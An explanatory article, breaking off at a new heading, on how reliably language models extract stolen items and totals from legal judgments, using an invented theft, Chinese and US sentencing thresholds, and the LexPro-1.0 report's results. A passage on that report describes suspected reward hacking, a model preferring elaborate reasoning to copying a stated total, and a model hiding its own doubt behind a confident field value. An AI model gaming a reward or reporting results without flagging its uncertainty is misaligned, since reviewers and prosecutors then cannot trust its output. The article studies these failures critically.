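# How reliably language models extract items and totals from legal case documents

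## What is a language model asked to extract from case documents?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. Because that writing covers many subjects, a lawyer can give the model a court judgment, describe in ordinary words what to look for, and get an answer without first training it on judgments. ChatGPT runs on such models.

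Prosecutors, courts, auditors and law firms use language models to pull facts, lists of items and sums of money out of their files, a task researchers call legal information extraction. Hou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence*, define it as taking legally important words or phrases from legal texts. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the targets as fine-grained key elements of judicial documents. Neither definition quite fits a sum such as the total value of stolen goods, because the document may not state the total, and the model then has to find the individual amounts and add them up. Hou and colleagues classify "crime amount calculation" as arithmetic rather than extraction, and they found arithmetic underrepresented in the standard tests of legal models.

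### Case documents and legal elements

A case document here means any record that a legal reviewer must read, such as an indictment, judgment, contract or invoice. Judgments have the most regular structure. They usually describe the facts, then give the court's reasoning and its decision. In countries with codified law, stock phrases mark where each part begins. Chinese criminal judgments, for example, use phrases like "this court found", "this court believes" and "the judgment is as follows". But Hou and colleagues examined a large collection of case documents and found errors in the marker phrases of roughly 10% of them, so a program that splits the text at those phrases will sometimes split it in the wrong place.

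The documents are also long and numerous. *LexPro-1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for Chinese prosecutors' work. The team kept only the key sections of each judgment, but these often still exceeded 5,000 words. Chinese courts published almost 11 million judgments online in 2025, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People’s Court Work Report, Part II* (2026).

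A legal element is a fact with legal consequences that someone wants to extract from a case document. Some elements are yes/no facts, such as whether the defendant surrendered voluntarily, whether the victim forgave the defendant, or whether there was a defence lawyer. Others are counts, such as the number of people with minor injuries or the number of months in a prison sentence. Others are amounts of money, such as the compensation a defendant paid or the value of stolen property. Chen and colleagues work with more than 79 elements for the crime of intentional injury alone.

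One correct record in the data, for a fight that ended in a death, has twelve entries, including 180 for the prison sentence in months, 1 for the number of deaths and 1 for voluntary surrender. The 1 for deaths is a count and the 1 for voluntary surrender means "yes", so anyone using the record needs to know which kind of value each entry holds.

### Legal inspection

China's prosecution offices, called procuratorates, review police files to decide on arrests and charges. They also check court judgments, including civil and administrative ones, and the State Council of China describes them as "State organs for legal supervision". A procuratorate that believes a judgment is wrong can lodge a protest, a formal challenge that brings the case before a court again. In one such case, described in China Daily's *Reviews help ensure justice* (2024), a court acquitted a man in 2018 of killing a woman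 and her son during a burglary in 1997. Prosecutors in Hebei province challenged the acquittal, and in January 2024 another court convicted him and imposed a death sentence with a reprieve.

Chinese procuratorates handled about 3.47 million cases of all kinds in 2025, according to the *最高人民检察院工作报告* (2026), the annual work report of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's highest prosecution office. They charged 176,958 people with theft, the second most common charge after dangerous driving. They also lodged 5,778 protests against criminal judgments they considered wrong. Courts decided 4,713 protests and, in 71.1% of those, changed the judgment or sent the case back for a new trial.

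Legal inspection is a review in which prosecutors or another official body go through case files and judgments to find errors and decide the legal consequences. Chen and colleagues write of "prosecutorial tasks" at the start of their report and "inspection tasks" at the end, apparently for the same work. "Inspection" looks like a literal translation of *jiancha* (检察), the Chinese word for what procuratorates do, whose two characters both have to do with checking and examining. China Policy's English profile of the national office, *Supreme People's Procuratorate 最高人民检察院*, likewise calls one of its staff an "inspector".

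The Supreme People's Procuratorate reports trials of a system that assists prosecutors throughout a criminal case. Shanghai Government Procurement's *检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求* is a tender document for a 2026 upgrade to a language model for prosecutors' legal supervision, and it refers to a national pilot plan from 2025.

Other institutions do similar work. Brazil's federal audit court, which investigates the use of federal money, helped develop a system that extracts the basic facts and allegations from complaints and drafts an analysis for an auditor. Pereira, Assumpcao and colleagues (2024) estimate in *INACIA* that an auditor needs about 30 hours for a case, at a cost of roughly $1,750, while the system takes under 20 minutes and costs about $10 before human review. In contract review, lawyers extract payment terms, renewal dates and limits on liability from agreements, sometimes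 from thousands of them when one company buys another. In litigation, many legal systems require each side to search its emails and records and disclose the relevant ones to its opponent.

### From the page to the answer

The details differ from system to system, but the usual process has five steps, and something can drop out at every one of them.

Extraction begins with converting the documents to text. Complaints to the Brazilian audit court have no strict format, and the supporting evidence can be anything from a photograph to an invoice to a full procurement contract. Some files contain searchable text, while others are only images and need optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts a picture of writing into characters. Pereira and colleagues first run a tool that reads searchable files, then use OCR when that tool finds no characters at all. If this rule is applied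 literally, a scanned invoice bound into an otherwise searchable file would never be processed with OCR. A bad conversion can also garble a digit, run two columns together or scramble the rows of a table.

Long documents then go through splitting or retrieval. Splitting cuts the text into pieces that are processed separately, which may divide a list of stolen goods in two. Retrieval passes on only what looks relevant. Usually the software selects passages, and the model never sees the items in passages the software leaves out. Chen and colleagues instead select legal elements for the model to look for. Their software converts each piece of the judgment and the name of each element into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then picks the closest element for each piece and gives the model the document and a shortened list of elements. They score this step by the share of the elements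 actually in the judgment that make the list. If a judgment contains five elements and the software retrieves four, the score is 80%, and the model isn't told to look for the fifth.

The instruction tells the model what to return. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026), a paper on predicting prosecutors' decisions, reproduces a real instruction. The model must turn a prosecutor's document into a single JSON object (plain text organized into labelled fields). The labels must match a fixed list that includes the date, the province, the facts, the relevant articles of law and the decision. The instruction also covers ambiguous cases. For example, if a document contains several versions of the facts, the model must keep only the last, which is the one prosecutors confirmed. This rule suits the purpose, but it excludes any item that appears only in an earlier version. A fact that has no field in the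 list may also be left out.

The model then writes its structured output, typically one value per field. Unless the instruction asks for a row per item, the output records a theft of several things as a single number and omits where in the document each amount appeared. In the correct records that Chen and colleagues print, an element that does not apply to the case has no entry. A missing entry can therefore mean either that the judgment contains no such fact or that the model overlooked it, and the output does not show which.

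Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to write out intermediate steps before answering, so these models produce more than the final record. Chen and colleagues encourage their model to work out the amount involved in a robbery case by counting the incidents, listing what the robbers took in each, finding the value of each item and then adding up the values. A reviewer can follow these steps only if the software saves them along with the finished fields.

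Finally, a lawyer or official uses the result. The Shanghai High People's Court's tender for court software, *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, describes a screen where the elements of a case appear automatically and the judge can edit them by hand. In Brazil, the auditor remains responsible for the recommendation that goes to the court. The person in charge can therefore correct errors in the record, but only the ones they notice. The record may then be used to produce other documents. Chen and colleagues include a template for a prosecutor's supervision decision, with blanks for the court, the case and the article of law, and an error in a field can pass straight into such a document.

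### An invented theft

The rest of this discussion uses a made-up case in which a thief enters a flat once and takes five things. The judgment lists a value for each, and the law in the example attaches a consequence to thefts of 2,000 yuan or more.

| Stolen item | Value (yuan) | Running total (yuan) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mobile phone | 860 | 860 |
| Bicycle | 540 | 1,400 |
| Watch | 380 | 1,780 |
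| Jacket | 190 | 1,970 |
| Power bank | 130 | 2,100 |

Suppose the task is to list what the thief took. If the output has the first four rows but not the power bank, the power bank is a missed item, meaning one that the document contains and the task asks for but the output lacks. If the output also lists a camera that appears nowhere in the judgment, the camera is a false item, meaning one the document does not support.

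A model can be good at avoiding incorrect items but poor at avoiding omissions, or the reverse. *大语言模型在法律事件检测中的效能评估* (roughly, "Evaluation of large language models in legal event detection", 2026) tested four Chinese models on finding events in court judgments. Precision, the share of reported events that are correct, was high overall, but recall, the share of actual events that the models reported, needed improvement. The stability of the results also needed improvement.

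The figure of 2,100 yuan is an aggregated total, meaning that it combines several amounts in the documents. If the court wrote that the goods were worth 2,100 yuan altogether, a model can copy this stated total. If the court gave only the five values, the model has to add them up. Some judgments contain both the total and the separate values, so a reviewer can compare them.

A wrong total can come from a missed item or from faulty addition. A model returns 1,970 yuan if it overlooks the power bank and adds the other four values correctly, but it might return the same total if it finds all five and adds them incorrectly. Someone who sees only the final figure cannot tell which error occurred, or even that the total is wrong.

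### Why invented citations are a different problem

The best-known failure of language models in law is inventing citations. In 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief that cited many cases ChatGPT had made up. Many more cases have followed. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a public database that lists over 2,000 rulings, from courts around the world, about material that AI had made up.

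An invented case is a false item that anyone can check by looking up its name and number. Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, runs a service that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. A flagged citation may still be real, but the reader knows which one to check. Hicks adds that other mistakes are harder to see, such as when a model silently leaves strong arguments from earlier filings out of a new brief.

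A missed item is the same kind of error as those dropped arguments. If an output lists a phone, a bicycle, a watch and a jacket, with a total of 1,970 yuan, but omits the power bank, a reviewer who checks each listed item against the judgment will find all four correct. The output has no entry that would lead the reviewer to look for the power bank.

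## Why can one missed item or one wrong total change a legal outcome?

The power bank in the invented theft is worth 130 yuan, about 6% of the total. Leaving it out can matter a great deal, because criminal law often sets thresholds based on amounts of money. A total above a threshold can make an act a prosecutable crime or expose the defendant to a longer sentence. The effect of a wrong total therefore depends largely on whether a threshold lies between it and the correct one.

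Chinese law relies heavily on quantitative thresholds. In *再论我国刑法中犯罪概念的定量因素* (roughly, "The quantitative element in the concept of crime, revisited"), Chu Huaizhi and Wang Yongle (2000) write that in other countries the legislature usually defines which conduct is criminal, and the justice system decides how much of it is enough. China's legislature puts both into the definition. Chu and Wang trace this to an old maxim that the law does not punish the multitude. They credit the approach with restraining the reach of criminal law, but also connect it to many of the hardest problems in Chinese criminal practice.

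### Chinese thresholds for theft and robbery

Article 264 of the National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) sets three sentencing ranges for theft, which apply to amounts that are "relatively large", "huge" and "especially huge". The article doesn't define these amounts. China's highest court and highest prosecution office defined them in a joint 2013 judicial interpretation, a binding explanation of how to apply a statute. Xinhua's *China raises threshold for recognizing theft* (2013) gives the thresholds as 1,000, 30,000 and 300,000 yuan, which are the lowest a province may use. The interpretation sets a minimum and maximum for each threshold, and provincial authorities choose a figure within those limits to suit local conditions.

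| Amount stolen | Where the line may lie (yuan) | Prison term |
|---|---:|---|
| Relatively large | 1,000–3,000 | Up to 3 years, or a lighter penalty |
| Huge | 30,000–100,000 | 3 to 10 years |
| Especially huge | 300,000–500,000 | 10 years or more, or life |

The 2013 interpretation is still in use. The Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026) cites it in Guiding Case 209, one of the model cases it publishes for prosecutors to follow.

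The lines change over time. The lowest was 500 yuan from 1998 until the two institutions raised it in 2013. Xinhua reported that they justified the increase by pointing to incomes, which had grown much faster than the line. Disposable income per person in cities rose from 5,160 yuan in 1997 to 23,903 yuan in 2012.

Robbery, which involves force or threats, has no minimum amount. Under Article 263, the ordinary sentence is three to ten years. If the amount is "huge", the range becomes ten years to life, or death. In a separate interpretation, the Supreme People's Court instructs judges to use the local theft threshold to decide what counts as huge. In a province where that threshold is 30,000 yuan, a robber who took property worth 31,000 yuan faces at least ten years. If a model misses one item worth 2,000 yuan, the total falls to 29,000 yuan and the minimum sentence appears to be three years.

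### Theft that is a crime at any amount

Theft can still be a crime when the total is below the lowest threshold. China Justice Observer's *What Is the Punishment for Stealing in China?* lists four other grounds for a theft conviction: stealing repeatedly, committing burglary, carrying a weapon while stealing, and picking pockets. Under the 2013 interpretation, three thefts within two years count as repeated theft. Pickpocketing includes stealing anything a person is carrying in a public place or on public transport, even if it isn't in a pocket.

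These routes depend on counts and yes/no facts. A model could add up every amount in a judgment correctly and still mislead a prosecutor by reporting two incidents when there were three.

According to Xinhua, the lowest threshold can fall by half if the thief has a criminal record for theft, steals disaster-relief money, or targets disabled people or hospital patients, among other circumstances. In a province with a threshold of 2,000 yuan, a thief with a theft record could face prosecution for stealing 1,000 yuan. If the model misses the record, the reviewer will compare a correct total with the wrong threshold.

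Prosecutors also have some discretion, so even a correct count of three thefts does not by itself determine whether they should approve an arrest. In Guiding Case 209, police wanted to arrest a suspect, Zhu, for repeated theft. The Supreme People's Procuratorate drew from the case the general rule that prosecutors should weigh the harm, the circumstances of the thefts and how blameworthy the offender was. If the conduct falls short of serious social harm, it is not a crime, and prosecutors should refuse to approve the arrest.

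### The invented theft at a line of 2,000 yuan

The thief in the invented case entered a flat, so how they got in matters. Breaking in would make it a burglary, which is a crime whatever the goods were worth. If instead the tenant let the thief in to repair a tap, and the thief was unarmed, had no record and had stolen nothing else, this is ordinary theft, and the amount decides whether it is a crime. The 2,000 yuan threshold is within the range that the interpretation allows.

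The full total of 2,100 yuan is 100 yuan above the 2,000-yuan threshold. Leaving out the power bank lowers the total by 6.2% to 1,970 yuan, which is 30 yuan below the threshold. A prosecutor who relied on the lower figure would conclude that the theft was not a crime. Police could still punish it as an administrative offence, but the thief would avoid prosecution and a criminal record.

Missing any item in the list, not just the power bank, would bring the total below 2,000 yuan, because each item is worth more than 100 yuan. In general, when a total is above a threshold, missing an item changes the result if the item is worth more than the difference between the total and the threshold.

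Listing a false item can have the opposite effect. If the thief had left the power bank behind, the true total would be 1,970 yuan and there would be no crime. A model that listed the power bank anyway would report 2,100 yuan, and the case would appear to call for prosecution.

### A much larger error with no effect on the range

If a theft in the same province involves goods worth 20,000 yuan, including a laptop worth 9,000, a model that misses the laptop reports a total of 11,000 yuan. The error is 45% of the correct total and about 70 times the value of the power bank. But both totals are above the local threshold of 2,000 yuan and below 30,000, the lowest possible threshold for a huge amount, so the sentencing range is up to three years either way.

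The mistake may still matter, because judges consider the amount when they choose a sentence within the range, and the laptop's owner will want it back or want compensation. But it doesn't turn a crime into a non-crime or move the defendant into another range the way the power bank did.

| Case | True total (yuan) | Reported total (yuan) | Error | Legal result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Power bank missed | 2,100 | 1,970 | 6% | Crime appears not to be one |
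| Laptop missed | 20,000 | 11,000 | 45% | Same sentencing range |

This makes average error a poor guide to legal risk. A tool that is usually within 7% of the correct total can still be far enough off to get the first case wrong. In the second case, an error six times as large could leave the range unchanged.

### Which amounts count

Sometimes a single item matters more than everything else in the case. The newspaper article *对盗窃案提出抗诉的背后* (roughly, "Behind the protest in a theft case", 2024) describes a 2021 burglary in the southern city of Haikou. A man cut through the security bars on a third-floor window, entered a home and left with a black backpack. DNA on a pair of pliers matched his. The resident said the backpack held 300,000 yuan in cash, but the man denied it. Two alleged accomplices were still at large.

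The trial court convicted him of burglary but found too little evidence to count the 300,000 yuan in cash. It sentenced him to one year in prison and fined him 3,000 yuan, and prosecutors filed a protest. With the cash included, the sentencing range would have started at three years anywhere in China, because no province may set the threshold for a "huge" amount above 100,000 yuan. In a province where "especially huge" begins at 300,000 yuan, the range would have started at ten years.

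The Haikou case illustrates a difficulty for extraction, although no language model was at fault. Prosecutors alleged a figure of 300,000 yuan, but the trial court did not include it in the total it accepted. A model that reported this figure as the amount stolen would misstate the judgment, even though the number appears in the file. An item list therefore needs to show each amount and whether it counts towards the total.

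Lawyers can also disagree about what to count even when nobody disputes the facts. Fu Liqing (2025), in *财产损害与盗窃罪认定* (roughly, "Property damage and the determination of theft"), argues that theft should require a loss to the victim's property as a whole. On this view, someone who takes an object and leaves its full price in cash has not committed theft, and neither has a creditor who takes money to settle a debt. Fu measures the amount stolen by the victim's overall economic loss at the time and limits what counts as payment.

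If the thief in the flat had left 150 yuan on the table, adding the five listed values would still give 2,100 yuan. If Fu's approach allowed the 150 yuan to be deducted, the amount would be 1,950 yuan, below the threshold. A model told only to "extract the amount stolen" has to use one method or the other, and the output may not show which.

### The American loss table

Federal courts in the United States use many more steps. Judges must first use the sentencing guidelines to calculate a recommended range in months, though they do not have to follow it. The range depends on the crime's offence level and the defendant's criminal history. Six extra levels roughly double the recommended sentence.

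Section 2B1.1 of the guidelines covers theft, property destruction and fraud. Its loss table adds as many as 30 offense levels, depending on how much money was lost. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raises every dollar threshold in the table, effective 1 November 2026 unless Congress passes a law to stop the change.

| Levels added | Loss of more than, from November 2026 | Loss of more than, before |
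|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | $9,000 | $6,500 |
| 4 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| 6 | $55,000 | $40,000 |
| 8 | $150,000 | $95,000 |
| 10 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| 12 | $350,000 | $250,000 |
| 14 | $750,000 | $550,000 |
| 16 | $2,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 18 | $5,000,000 | $3,500,000 |
| 20 | $15,000,000 | $9,500,000 |
| 22 | $35,000,000 | $25,000,000 |
| 24 | $90,000,000 | $65,000,000 |
| 26 | $200,000,000 | $150,000,000 |
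| 28 | $350,000,000 | $250,000,000 |
| 30 | $750,000,000 | $550,000,000 |

The change is an adjustment for inflation, the first since 2015. The Commission calculated that $1.00 in 2014 was equivalent to $1.36 in 2025. The old first line of $6,500 becomes $8,840, which rounds to $9,000. The Commission rounded larger amounts more coarsely, so some lines rose by a larger percentage than others. The old line of $95,000 becomes $129,200, but amounts over $100,000 are rounded to the nearest $50,000, so the new line is $150,000, an increase of 58%.

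As in the Chinese examples, the size of an error doesn't determine whether it changes the result. A loss of exactly $9,000 adds no levels, while a loss of $9,001 adds two. But if a model reported $800,000 instead of $1,900,000, the table would add 14 levels in both cases.

The effect of a wrong total also depends on the crime. Robbery has its own loss table, which now begins at $25,000. Suppose a model reports a loss of $24,000 when the correct figure is $30,000. Both amounts add four levels for theft, but for robbery the correct figure adds one level and the wrong one adds none.

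A correct total can also give the wrong answer if the software uses an old table. A loss of $120,000 added eight offence levels under the old table and adds six under the new one. For fines, the date of the crime also matters, because the U.S. Sentencing Commission instructs courts to use the old fine ranges for crimes committed between 1 November 2015 and 31 October 2026. At offence levels 20 to 22, the old range for an individual is $15,000 to $150,000 and the new one is $20,000 to $200,000. A missed or misread date can change the fine even when every dollar amount is correct.

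The Commission considered but did not adopt a simpler table, which would have had fewer thresholds for a wrong total to cross. Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* reports that one proposal would have removed half of the 16 tiers. Based on sentences from fiscal year 2024, this change and the inflation adjustment together would have affected 66% of the people sentenced under the relevant guidelines.

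### A correct amount and the wrong threshold

*The Cases LJP Never Sees*, a paper on predicting prosecutors' decisions, describes a real case in which the choice of threshold decided the outcome. A village officer in China falsified records of compensation for land used in gas extraction, involving a total of 47,550 yuan over several years. The researchers gave the facts to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, and asked what the prosecutors should do.

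The model treated the officer as a state functionary, which made the crime corruption. The threshold for corruption in that case was 30,000 yuan, so the model recommended prosecution. The prosecutors, however, had decided that helping to distribute this kind of compensation did not make the officer a state functionary. The relevant crime was therefore embezzlement by company personnel, with a threshold of 60,000 yuan. Since 47,550 yuan is below that threshold, the conduct was not a crime and they did not prosecute.

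The model had the right amount but was wrong about the officer's legal role, which led it to the wrong line. Rechecking the addition would not have helped.

The paper's wider results suggest that models perform poorly on decisions of this kind. The researchers tested seven models on 4,630 real cases and scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. The average F1 was 0.90 for cases that prosecutors took to court and 0.42 for those they dropped because the conduct was not a crime or the law excluded liability. The second group includes cases unrelated to money, such as self-defence, so its score does not measure only errors about thresholds.

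The low score also partly reflects how rare these cases are in the collection. When one kind of case is rare, mistakes on even a small share of the common kind produce many false alarms, which lowers precision. Gemini scored 0.56 on the full collection, but between 0.83 and 0.85 on a sample of 100 cases with equal numbers of each type of decision.

Errors at this stage matter because few defendants win at trial. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* reports an acquittal rate below 0.1% in Chinese public prosecutions since 2010. The rate is low partly because prosecutors drop many weak cases before trial. If a wrong total or threshold makes a minor matter look like a crime, the best chance to correct the error is before the indictment.

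## What went wrong when models read Chinese criminal judgments?

Chen and colleagues at Shandong University published the LexPro-1.0 report in March 2025. It contains early real examples of an overlooked item and a wrong total, the two errors in the invented theft. Along with average scores, it includes about two dozen model outputs, most of them next to the correct record, so readers can see what the models left out.

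The team wanted a model that prosecutors would use, but wrote that prosecutors remained hesitant because they could not see how a language model reached its answer and often found the output hard to read. Existing tests did little to reassure them, since many used multiple-choice questions that had little in common with casework.

### The data and the models

The team collected millions of legal documents from 31 provinces, covering more than 20 types of crime. For the main dataset, they mostly chose judgments and left out rulings, which tend to settle procedural matters. They also excluded documents from before 2020 because the law changes. They used automatic rules and manual checking to make the correct records for extraction.

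They started from three DeepSeek-R1-Distilled models, with 14 billion (14B), 32 billion (32B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek trained other developers' models on text written by its own large reasoning model, R1. The 14B and 32B versions are based on Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the 70B version is based on a Llama model from the American company Meta.

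Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned these models by training them further on examples with correct answers. They began with questions about four basic Chinese laws. The 70B model ranked last of the three after this training, which the team attributed to Llama's limited support for Chinese. They fine-tuned only the 14B and 32B models for element extraction.

### Three wrong amounts

Chen and colleagues describe three judgments from which a model extracted the wrong sum of money, but they do not report how often such errors occurred.

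In one robbery judgment, the robber took two items worth 663 yuan together, and the task was to extract the total. Qwen2.5-72B returned 585.3, the value of the first item alone, so it missed 77.7 yuan, or about 12% of the total. A DeepSeek-distilled model found both items and returned the correct total. Qwen's error would not have changed the sentencing range, because both figures are far below any province's threshold for a "huge" amount.

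The team found that DeepSeek consistently did better on similar tasks, so they chose it as their base model. They do not report the number of tasks or the scores. The comparison also doesn't show that one model family is better than another, because the DeepSeek 14B is itself a Qwen model and the 70B is a Llama model. Both were trained on R1's step-by-step answers, which may explain the better result, but one robbery case is too little evidence to tell.

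Working step by step can also cause errors. Another robbery judgment stated that the total was 9,999 yuan, so the model only had to copy the figure. The DeepSeek model instead reconstructed the whole robbery, worked through the individual items and got the total wrong. If it had also reported the stated total, a reviewer would at least have seen the mismatch and checked the judgment.

Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developers intended. They suggest that an imperfect reward may have taught the model to prefer elaborate reasoning to plain copying. They did not test this guess by changing the reward, and the distilled models learned by imitating R1's text, so they would have picked up any such habit indirectly. The model may instead have overlooked the sentence with the total, or taken "extract the total" as an instruction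 to calculate it.

The other example concerns a defendant who had raised money from the public. She had repaid part of it, most of the investors had forgiven her, and the court fined her 20,000 yuan. The judgment did not include the amount she had repaid. The team gave a model the same text twice and asked for the compensation amount. One run returned 20,000 and the other 0.

In the run that returned 20,000, the model wrote in its reasoning that the judgment gave no specific amount of compensation, then used the fine because it was the only explicit figure. The finished field showed no sign of this doubt. In the run that returned 0, the model reasoned that a fine is probably not compensation. Chen and colleagues blame incomplete legal knowledge, and they saw similar problems in the full-size R1, which has 671 billion parameters. But the model distinguished the fine from compensation in one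 of the two runs, so it was able to do so, though not reliably.

They treat 0 as the correct answer, which is debatable. The defendant had paid something, and a prosecutor who read 0 in that field could conclude she had paid nothing. "Not stated" would be a better entry than either number.

### The test on injury cases

The only extraction error rates are for a different crime, intentional injury. The elements extracted in those cases are mostly counts and yes/no facts, so the error rates do not measure how well a model adds up stolen goods. The team used over 50,000 samples for training and more than 10,000 for testing.

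| Model | Recall before fine-tuning | Precision before | Recall after | Precision after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14B | 31.2% | 72.1% | 78.1% | 86.8% |
| 32B | 33.9% | 71.9% | 75.7% | 84.2% |

The figures here are averages over the provinces. Before fine-tuning, the 14B model returned less than a third of the elements in the correct records, although most of what it returned was right. After fine-tuning, it still missed more than a fifth of them, and the larger model scored slightly lower than the 14B model.

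The correct record for the fatal fight, one of the printed cases, has twelve entries. The untuned model returned six, leaving out the death, the use of a weapon, the defence lawyer, the attached civil claim, the confession and the number of defendants (one). It also gave the prison sentence as 15 (years) instead of 180 (months). If that counts as an error, the model got five entries right, which is 42% of the twelve in the record (recall) and 83% of the six it returned (precision).

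The fine-tuned model returned eleven of the twelve entries and missed the civil claim. Chen and colleagues print this case twice. One caption mentions the missing claim, while the other calls the fine-tuned results "entirely correct" even though the output below it lacks the same entry. Chen and colleagues had the correct record on the same page, but a prosecutor checking a new judgment would have no such record to compare against.

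The results also varied a great deal between provinces. The table gives recall for five of them.

| Province | 14B before fine-tuning | 14B after | 32B after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beijing | 36.3% | 89.5% | 88.8% |
| Guangdong | 24.3% | 72.4% | 47.8% |
| Shandong | 19.2% | 59.2% | 51.4% |
| Yunnan | 18.1% | 51.8% | 45.2% |
| Anhui | 20.0% | 48.5% | 50.3% |

In Anhui the fine-tuned 14B model missed more than half of the elements, and its precision was 59.2%, compared with 94.3% in Beijing. The team does not explain the gap. The untuned model also had low recall and precision in Anhui, Yunnan and Shandong, so the documents or the correct records from these provinces may differ from the rest. For example, the automatic rules may have worked less well on local phrasing. But such differences don't easily explain the result in Guangdong, where the 32B model's recall was almost 25 points lower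 than the 14B model's.

Document length also makes these scores hard to interpret. The team capped the input at 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, but the trimmed judgments often exceeded 5,000 words. Many would not have fitted, and the report does not explain what happened to the excess text. If the software cut off the end, the model may never have seen the sentence the court imposed, and the set-up would have caused some of the missed items. The team also capped the output at 512 tokens. That is enough for a finished record but could be too little for an untuned reasoning model, which writes out its thinking first.

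### The kinds of error

Chen and colleagues sort the untuned models' mistakes into several classes. The largest problem was incomplete extraction. In one case the model returned four entries and left out a ten-month prison sentence. Other omissions were less serious. For example, the model often gave the number of people with second-degree minor injuries but not the total with minor injuries, which a reader could work out in a simple case.

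Incorrect extraction covers wrong values and false items, such as a voluntary surrender when the defendant had not surrendered. The team attributes both classes of error largely to a lack of legal training. Models also skip things that are on the page for reasons that aren't specific to law.

Wrong units were a separate kind of error. The instruction asked for all sentences in months, but the 15 given for the fatal fight was clearly not in months. For probation, the untuned model often wrote 1 where the record had 12. The team reads this as one year, but the model also wrote 1 for probation periods of 8 and 24 months. The 1 more likely meant "yes, there was probation", and reading it as a number of months would be badly wrong.

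The models also returned elements that were not on the list they had to use. Some were invented, but others were real facts under a different name. In one case the list had an entry for a mentally ill person with reduced criminal responsibility. The untuned model instead returned two entries, one for intellectual disability and one for limited criminal responsibility. A program that compares labels would probably count one missed item and two false ones, although a prosecutor would learn much the same thing from the output. The model therefore noticed more than its recall of 31.2% suggests.

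The records treated as correct may also contain errors. The team cites an entry for "no adverse effects" as a clear hallucination, or invented element, but the correct record they print for that case contains the same entry. They also say the model was wrong to report the victim's forgiveness, which is in the record too. Either the record or the commentary must be wrong, and if some of the records are wrong, so are some of the scores.

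Finally, some outputs were unreadable. Even after fine-tuning, a model sometimes produced garbled characters or copied part of the judgment after the finished record.

### A reward for working in four steps

To deal with such problems, Chen and colleagues added reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs. In the variant they chose, the model writes a group of answers to the same question and each answer receives a reward *r*. The software then calculates how far each answer is above or below the group's average:

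advantage = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When every answer in a group has the same reward, the advantages are all zero, so training doesn't favor any of them.

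One kind of reward was for a readable process, such as the four steps for a robbery amount: counting the incidents, listing what the robbers took, valuing each item and adding up the values. In the invented theft, a model that left the power bank off its list could still show every step clearly, but it would reach the wrong total of 1,970 yuan. A rule that rewards the model for showing its steps would give this answer as much credit as the correct one. The rule would have to compare the list with the judgment to catch the omission, and the team describes no such check.

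The steps also don't use a stated total. In the 9,999-yuan case, a model that followed them would add up the items, which is what the team criticises. An obvious remedy would be to add a first step of looking for a total in the text.

It is unclear how much the four steps helped. The team reports that reinforcement learning largely got rid of garbled and copied text, but they publish no before-and-after figures for amounts.

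*CoT-RAG* (2025), a paper on combining step-by-step reasoning with retrieval, splits up the task in a similar way. The model answers one question about each theft and then a question about the total. In the worked example, thefts of 1,500 and 7,000 yuan add up to 8,500. In the case text, three people split the 1,500 yuan, with 750 going to one and 375 to each of the others. A model that added up every amount would count this money twice, and asking about one theft at a time should make that less likely. The method only works if there is a question for every theft.

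### Longer descriptions, worse retrieval

The team also tested the retrieval step, which matches the judgment to the names of legal elements. Many of these names are only a word or two, such as "detention", so the team expected fuller descriptions to help and had a language model write them. It described "detention" as a short-term sentence, usually of one to six months, during which the person keeps some freedom.

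The software retrieved a smaller share of the true elements with these descriptions than with the bare names, and several other Chinese matching models gave similar results. Chen and colleagues suspect that general-purpose matching models do not distinguish legal concepts well, and that the descriptions don't reflect how judgments are written. This is plausible given the descriptions they print, which explain what detention is, whereas a judgment imposes five months of detention without explaining the term. The descriptions of detention and supervision, a lighter penalty, also both mention restricting freedom without removing it completely, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

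The design has another limit that better descriptions would not remove. The software picks one element for each piece of text, so a judgment in eight pieces can produce a list of at most eight elements. The fatal fight has twelve elements, so at least four would be missing from the list before the model read any of the text.

### Later results on similar tasks

The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025. Later studies of related tasks found better results on some of them.

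In *What Are the Facts?* (2025), Bendová, Knap and colleagues extracted the description of the crime from Slovak criminal judgments. Gemini Flash 2.0 matched human annotations in about 90% of cases. A carefully written set of text patterns did about as well without any language model, because the courts set off these descriptions with distinctive wording and spacing. This task is much easier than finding every stolen item in a description, since it only requires copying out one marked passage.

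In *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first Chinese benchmark of legal mathematics. They write that general models can calculate amounts but often overlook steps the law requires. Like the Shandong team, they used reinforcement learning to teach a model the proper procedure.

The most encouraging figure comes from *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well models write the reasoning and decision of a Chinese judgment when given the facts. To score the drafts, another model, Qwen3-Plus, extracted defined elements such as charges, fines and payments, with an average accuracy of 99.41%. The scoring also separates criminal fines from payments such as compensation in civil cases, two categories that the DeepSeek model confused.

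This task was easier than in the robbery cases because Hu and colleagues told Qwen3-Plus which elements to look for, and the drafts contained only the court's reasoning and decision. Lists of stolen goods usually appear earlier in a judgment, in the findings of fact.

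## Why do models miss items that are on the page?

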